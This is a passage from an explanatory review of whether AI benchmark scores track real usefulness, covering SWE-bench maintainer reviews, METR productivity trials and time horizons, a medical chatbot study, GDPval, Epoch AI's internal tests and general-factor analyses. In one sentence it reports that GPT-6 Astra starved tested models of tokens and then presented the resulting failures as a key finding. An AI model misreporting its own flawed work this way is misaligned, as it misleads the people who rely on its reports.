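Rankings are less reliable among models with similar scores or unequal preparation. On AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the models' rankings on the original and the new questions. Yet GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, because it lost 19 points while several models with similar scores lost 13 to 15. The leading models on Verified and GPQA are now within a point or two of each other, so a small difference in exposure could decide which ranks first.

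## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

SWE-bench credits a model for any patch that passes the hidden tests, but a patch is no use to a project until the maintainers merge it. Maintainers told METR they would merge far fewer of these patches than the benchmark counts as successful.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 47 human-written gold patches. METR did not tell them where any patch came from. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would on GitHub, and gave their main reason.

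Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, making 475 attempts, so their average benchmark score was about 56%. The maintainers' approval rate was 35 points lower, or about 21%. METR adjusts for strict or inconsistent reviewing by dividing this rate by the 68% approval rate for human patches. The adjusted rate is about 31%, which is 25 points below the benchmark score. Using the exact data, METR calculates a gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

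METR's standard error does not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. Moving that figure up or down by its own standard error puts the gap between 22 and 28 points, so the main result holds. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so the 68% does not mean that those patches were bad. The rating suggests that many rejections were about finishing touches.

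The mildest common complaint about the models' patches was code quality, such as wordy code or a style that ignored the project's rules. More seriously, some patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and others didn't fix the issue at all, although they passed every hidden test. The mix of problems varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but failed review for code quality. The benchmark score rose, but the share of patches a maintainer would merge hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't measure.

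The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. Among models that set records when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, approval rose faster than test scores.

METR acknowledges limits to what the study can support. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested came out in September 2025.

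Newer models still have a similar weakness on at least some kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 284 tasks that go beyond fixing bugs. In the refactoring tasks, the model has to reorganise code without changing what it does. Engineers wrote a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the model had removed the old code it replaced. Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but met all the essential checklist items 15 to 40 percentage points less often. A language model judged whether the items were met, so this is weaker evidence than a maintainer's verdict.

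### Whether AI makes experienced developers faster

A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save time if fixing it is quicker than writing one from scratch. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

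The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a task takes m minutes by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing the result takes c minutes, and the developer can use the result with probability a. If the result is unusable, the developer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is then

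T = c + (1 − a) × m

Trying AI first saves time only if the chance that the developer can use the result is greater than the time spent on the attempt divided by the time the task takes without AI. If the attempt takes 25 minutes and the task takes 60 without AI, the break-even point is about 42%. The task takes 61 minutes on average when 40% of results are usable, and 37 minutes when 80% are. A gain in reliability may therefore save no time until reliability passes the break-even point. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, so they needed less time to do the tasks themselves.

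METR ran a larger trial in late 2025 and published the results in a February 2026 update. The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) time tasks took when developers could use AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | Returning from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

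Both late-2025 ranges include zero, and METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks where they thought AI would help most, since random assignment might forbid using it. AI made less difference on the remaining tasks, so the true saving was probably larger than the table shows. The trial that found a slowdown is evidence about early 2025 and doesn't show that current tools slow people down.

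### Rewriting whole programs

The strongest sign that skill at software repair carries over to paid work comes from a very different task, rewriting a large program in another programming language. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude moved the project, about 535,000 lines of code, from Zig to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

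That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read, so the supervision must have consisted mostly of running the new program and investigating whatever went wrong. A port is well suited to this because the old program defines what the new one should do, its tests already exist, and an engineer who doubts part of the new version can run both programs on the same input and compare the results.

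GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent went more slowly. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the same work would once have taken a team a year or two.

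Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Neither project had a comparison group, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own savings by about 40 percentage points. But an error of that size would not make a few months of work look like a year or two. Even if the true figure for GitHub were a team of three for six months, the saving would be large. The accounts are less informative about how easy the new code will be to maintain. Difficulty of maintenance was the maintainers' most common kind of complaint about quality, and it may take years to show.

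### How METR measures task length

METR also tracks progress by task length, which is easier to relate to work than a percentage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, including 66 new short ones, and ran models on the same tasks.

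METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For 80% success, the expression inside σ has to be 1.39. If β were 0.6, that would mean tasks 2.3 halvings shorter than h, or about a fifth as long. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete only five-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

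A horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, most of which have clear goals and automatic scoring. It does not mean that the model works for that long, or that it can do every job of that length.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is closer to three and a half working days than to the working week described in some press reports, including *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

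The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher, noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the old task set had few long tasks. People had never completed many of those, so their lengths were educated guesses. The November tasks are longer, but most of their human times are estimates too. Analysis choices matter more as a task set runs out of hard items. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' fell by less.

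In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. For instance, METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone underestimate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail.

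Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the fast early progress was within the range where difficulty hardly changed, while the recent doublings are all well beyond it and harder to achieve.

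The horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR applied the same method to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the hidden tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

### Judgement, and work inside AI companies

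For its November update, METR added tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

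AI companies can see how well their models do on ordinary assignments, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, checkable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that models complete real work with 80% success when it would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

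Those ratios are probably too high. The longer figures are extrapolations from general benchmark scores, not METR measurements of the same models, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data to make the comparison. Employees may also hand over only the awkward parts of a job. But even if the true ratio were five, a manager who planned staffing from the chart would greatly overestimate how much work the models could do.

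METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a more favourable picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. If so, AI is doing a great deal of useful work there. However, the estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also relies partly on benchmarks to measure the pace, so it can't serve as independent proof that benchmark gains lead to useful work.

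### Medical advice from chatbots

Medical exam results have been a poor guide to how well chatbots help the public. This may be because someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache can't test the answer the way a software developer can test a model's code by running it.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and others, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized study of this question with 1,298 participants in the UK. They read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache on a night out. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

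When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

The conversations show why the other 60 points were lost. Participants often left out important details because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models often named a relevant condition at some point, but usually alongside wrong ones, and participants had no good way to choose between them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

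Only part of the failure came from the conversation. Working alone, the models chose the right course of action just 56.3% of the time, compared with under 44.2% for the people using them. The models were excellent at naming conditions, which is close to what medical exams test, but much less good at deciding how urgent a case is, which involves weighing risks.

The study has limits. The participants were pretending to be ill, and real patients might give more details or ask more questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask for missing information before they answer, which would address one of the main causes. The lesson about method would still hold, because the exam score for the model alone did not predict how well the person and the model would do together. Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients played by a language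 model. These did considerably better than real people, so testing with them, though cheaper, would also have missed the problem.

### Work samples from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tries to measure useful work more broadly. The company chose nine sectors that each make up a large share of the US economy, picked 44 occupations within them, and had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task comes with the files a worker would need and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

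Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one or calls a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

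Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the model's score. If a model and the professionals were equally good and graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, the model would score 55% instead of 50%. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%. The graders evidently judged most of its work to be as good as a professional's or better.

An 85% score doesn't mean the model could do 85% of the job. A product can beat one other product and still not be good enough to use, because both could need changes. Graders of the same task agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. The person who wrote each task had also already done part of the work by deciding what to produce and gathering the files.

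The choice of occupations is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark for leading models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, instead of following each field's share of the economy. Their alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest overall but did badly on software engineering. Even the top score on a test of real work is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job.

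### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

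Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back on every task in the test. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

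A single mistake like this can ruin a project even when most of the steps are right. A reader who trusted the report would accept a false result, and finding the error takes someone who knows how such experiments go wrong. In the formula for developers' time, the review time c is high and the probability a of a usable result is close to zero.

Six newer models took the test in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they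 preferred their own output to better work by people.

The 17-point gap is limited evidence because it comes from only 11 tasks. One task can move the average by up to nine points, so doing much better on two or three would be enough to produce the gap. Epoch's work is also unusual, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat two models with the same benchmark score as interchangeable.

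Models have also made real progress on this test. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Staff now partly automate that step. Claude's best average also rose from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. Usefulness on a task like this can rise suddenly, because someone still has to check everything when a model meets nine of ten requirements, but not once it reliably meets all ten.

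### What separates the cases

Benchmark gains carried over best to work whose results were easy to check. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting some step right, and a test catches every failure. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Without a test, the agent can't tell which of its five attempts succeeded. This is how an agent can port half a million lines of code and still not produce a usable research plan. The check has to cover what matters, though. The hidden tests in SWE-bench are easy to run but don't measure code quality, and about half of the patches that pass them would fail review.

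Easy-to-check tasks also help during training, because developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to benchmark, train for and delegate. Benchmarks with automatic scoring therefore overstate progress on work as a whole, even if every test item is sound.

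Clear instructions and existing context also matter, partly because they are work that someone has already done. An old program specifies its replacement in complete detail, and a GDPval task comes with its files attached. Epoch's tasks required the models to gather some of the context themselves, and the developers in METR's trial knew things about their projects that weren't written in any issue or document. As companies write more of this down for AI agents to read, some tasks may move into the easier group even if the models don't change.

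Whether human involvement helps depends on the person. In Sumner's port, an engineer could tell a serious failure from a trivial one. In the medical study, people using the model got worse results than the model did alone, because they could not supply the right facts or recognise the right diagnosis. A company deciding whether to adopt a model should therefore test it with the people who will use it. Those tests are slower and more expensive than a benchmark, and each covers only one kind of work.

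None of these studies varied one condition at a time. The program rewrites had good tests, a full specification and an expert in charge, so they can't show which of these a project could do without. A good first step would be to extend METR's maintainer study by letting the models revise their patches after a first review and counting how many the maintainers then accept.

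## Whether different benchmarks measure one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. Epoch AI measured this with a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

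The small gap between those figures makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures one particular skill. Bean and colleagues explain that a valid test should correlate with tests of similar abilities, and only with those. If a mathematics score predicts a coding score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score, it may not be measuring mathematics in particular.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks arises because models have improved over time. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will correlate more strongly for this reason.

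### How much one factor explains

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human test scores. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the differences in many scores. A simpler relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then the best weighted sum for what is left, and so on. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures this share of the variation:

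share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five tests that correlate at 0.71 give 77%. Five unrelated tests still give 20%.

Published estimates of how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single general factor explains differ widely. Kearns (2026) summarises three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues, and adds a new one in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Krakauer (2026) analysed major models released up to 2025 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

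| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 | 33%* |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Kearns, 2026 | 4,395 | 19 | 72%* |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures with an asterisk are shares of the variation that all the factors together explain, not of the total variation, so they are not strictly comparable with the other figures.

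Krakauer's 90% is partly an effect of release dates, but the common factor is real, at least as a statistical pattern. Release dates alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. That shared time trend alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two tests. After Krakauer removed the time trend from every benchmark, GSM8K and GPQA still correlated at 0.47, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Krakauer shuffled the original scores at random, the share exceeded 41% only one time in twenty.

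Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Its share fell from 92% among models released in the year to March 2024 to 77% among those released over the next six months. But each figure comes from seven models, and with so few, shuffled scores can produce a share of nearly 60%, so the drop is weak evidence that the factor has weakened.

### The component that picked out Claude

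Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, and found a first component that captured about half the variation in scores. Every benchmark Epoch listed for this component had a positive weight, so improving on any of them raised a model's score on the component. GPQA Diamond had the highest weight, at 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23.

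The second component was harder to interpret. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, which makes it more believable than an unexplained pattern of the same size.

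After removing the common factor from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between them were negative, and takes this as a sign that models specialise, gaining one ability at the expense of another. But removing the factor almost guarantees negative correlations, because the remainders of a model's five scores have to sum to roughly zero and so can't all rise together. Their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

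### From percentages to a scale of ability

Correlations show whether models finish in the same order, but not how far apart they are. Item response theory, which researchers also use to find faulty questions, provides a scale for this. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope a sets how quickly success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

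ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds, but not in percentage points.

Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard and a is 1. A model that improves from 50% to 60% moves from odds of 1 to odds of 1.5, a gain in ability of ln(1.5), or 0.41. A model that improves from 90% to 95% moves from odds of 9 to odds of 19, a gain of ln(19/9), or 0.75. The five-point rise reflects almost twice as large a gain in ability as the ten-point rise. It also halves the model's failures, while the ten-point rise cuts them by a fifth.

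The size of a gain in log-odds depends on whether the test is sound. A rise from 90% to 95% is normally a gain of 0.75. If 4% of the questions have wrong answer keys and the model always fails them, its odds of success on the remaining questions rise from 15:1 to 95:1, a gain of 1.85. Guessing matters more at lower scores. On a four-option test, correcting for blind guesses changes the gain between 50% and 60% from 0.41 to 0.56, but hardly affects the gain between 90% and 95%.

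Gains near the top are also harder to measure, so even a large improvement in ability may be difficult to tell from luck. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the 0.75 gain near the top has a standard error of about 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the 0.41 gain lower down.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so an ability of 3 isn't three times an ability of 1. As Land and Bikel point out, adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and a change of unit can be offset by adjusting the slopes.

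### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single benchmarks saturate, the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which applies nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

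Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and all slopes are 1. An old model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If the same model scores 50% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. A new model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark then has a capability of 3, although it was never tested on the easy one.

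The actual scores don't fit this pattern exactly, so a program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

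Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability. They acknowledge that this isn't literally true but find that it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. SWE-bench Verified was an exception, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be excellent in its own field.

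The index also has the same faults as its benchmarks, and developers can raise a model's value by training for the tests in the index. Because the index uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's influence, even though the questions would be the same.

According to Epoch AI, the top value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini started the faster trend at 136.6, o1 reached 142.7 in December 2024, and o3 reached 147.1 in April 2025. The rate over those first seven months was about 18 points a year, but the individual values are uncertain. The 90% range for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0.

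When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, not far from the 3.6 months METR reported in November. The agreement makes the trend more credible, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

### What else could produce a common factor

Benchmark scores can share a strong common factor even if no general ability produces it. Suppose a developer has separate teams for mathematics, vision and coding, and no team's work helps the others. If all three teams make progress every year, each new model will beat the last in all three areas, and an analyst will find a strong common factor in the scores.

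Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent explanation is right, since they would have less reason to buy it if training on one task reliably improved the rest.

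The explanations lead to different forecasts. If abilities are separate, models can keep improving at every kind of task only while developers can pay for progress on each one.

Model size is another possible cause. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models using their scores on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They divided each model's performance into a general factor and a remainder specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose consistently with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Beyond the general factor, larger models had an extra advantage on MMLU-Pro, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, but almost none on GPQA.

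Training compute also raises scores on many tests at once, so developers who can afford more of it score higher. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute used in training.

A general ability could still exist, since model size and computation might work by increasing one. But finding a common factor isn't enough to establish what caused it.

A large number of models can also make results seem more certain than they are. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 partly for this reason. Hardy and colleagues instead adjusted for each model's submitter, size and type of training. About 90% of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 10% when ranked by the general factor,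 but only one stayed in the top 1%. A common factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably identifying the best.

The choice of benchmarks limits what a general factor can represent. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. Every task also runs on a computer and produces a score, so a factor they share might be specific to such tasks. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for those models.

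### Why the comparison with human intelligence is disputed

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer's review, the first component of human test scores typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation. Independently built sets of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g also predicts education and job performance.

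Psychologists still disagree about whether g causes test scores to correlate or only summarizes the correlations. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate because each one draws on many small mental processes, some of which they share. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important, unrelated processes and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong g, even though the example includes no general ability.

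According to a later theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. This mutual reinforcement would also produce correlated scores without one common cause.

Both ideas could apply to language models. Questions in biology and law both require following instructions and ruling out options, and text about one subject may help a model learn another. But the comparison with people has problems. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, because including five-year-olds and adults in one sample would inflate the correlations. Mixing models from 2023 and 2025 has much the same effect. Models, unlike people, can also be designed to do well on a known set of tests, and developers routinely check them against popular benchmarks.

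A common factor describes differences within a group, not how capable any member is. If ten pocket calculators range from broken to perfect, their scores on addition, multiplication and square roots will correlate strongly, but even the best one can only calculate. Krakauer's 90% is therefore no evidence that models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor general achievement, which is closer to what a school exam measures.

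### Separating size, error and ability

Kearns tried to separate the effects of model size, measurement error and distinct capabilities on benchmark scores. Ordinary factor analysis allows for error on each test, such as a model misreading an unusual answer format, but does not account for size. Predictions based on size alone cannot explain differences between models of the same size. Principal component analysis does not separate out measurement error, so a test's quirks can be mistaken for part of a capability.

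In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, an AI system's size influences several capabilities, which produce its scores, along with some error. The data covered 4,395 AI systems on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing, then converted them to a form of log-odds.

Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variation. The new model found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

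The thesis's own comparisons suggest that the dominant factor broke up because Kearns stopped using raw percentages, rather than because the analysis included size. A version that used log-odds but left out size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). All three new factors were also still related to size. The comparisons show that the apparent strength of a general factor can depend on the scale used for the scores, which is a problem for every analysis of raw percentages.

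Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predicted scores on a left-out task. For each of the 19 tasks, he or she estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the AI models in the bottom 80% on the left-out task to learn how capabilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, measured in log-odds, was 1.156 for the new model and 1.473 for one based on principal components. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from one task, in which the AI model reads a person's schedule for the day and works out when they could have done something else.

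Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.561. A model's results on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information that its size doesn't, which is evidence against the common factor being only size. But all 19 tasks are multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether these capabilities would predict scores on a different kind of benchmark, such as software repair.

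## Whether the gains show general human-level reasoning

A common factor in benchmark scores doesn't show how models compare with people. "General human-level reasoning" can mean at least three things. Average parity means doing as well as people across a wide range of tasks, where strengths can offset weaknesses. Complete parity means matching people on every task that most people can do. Learning parity means learning unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do.

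The same system can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose people score 80% on each of ten tasks, and a model scores 95% on nine of them and 20% on the tenth. The model has average parity because its average is 87.5%, but it lacks complete parity because it scores below people on the tenth task. The scores don't measure learning parity, because they don't show how much practice the model needed.

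### A definition of general intelligence with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a 100-point scale for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. The scale gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

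| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
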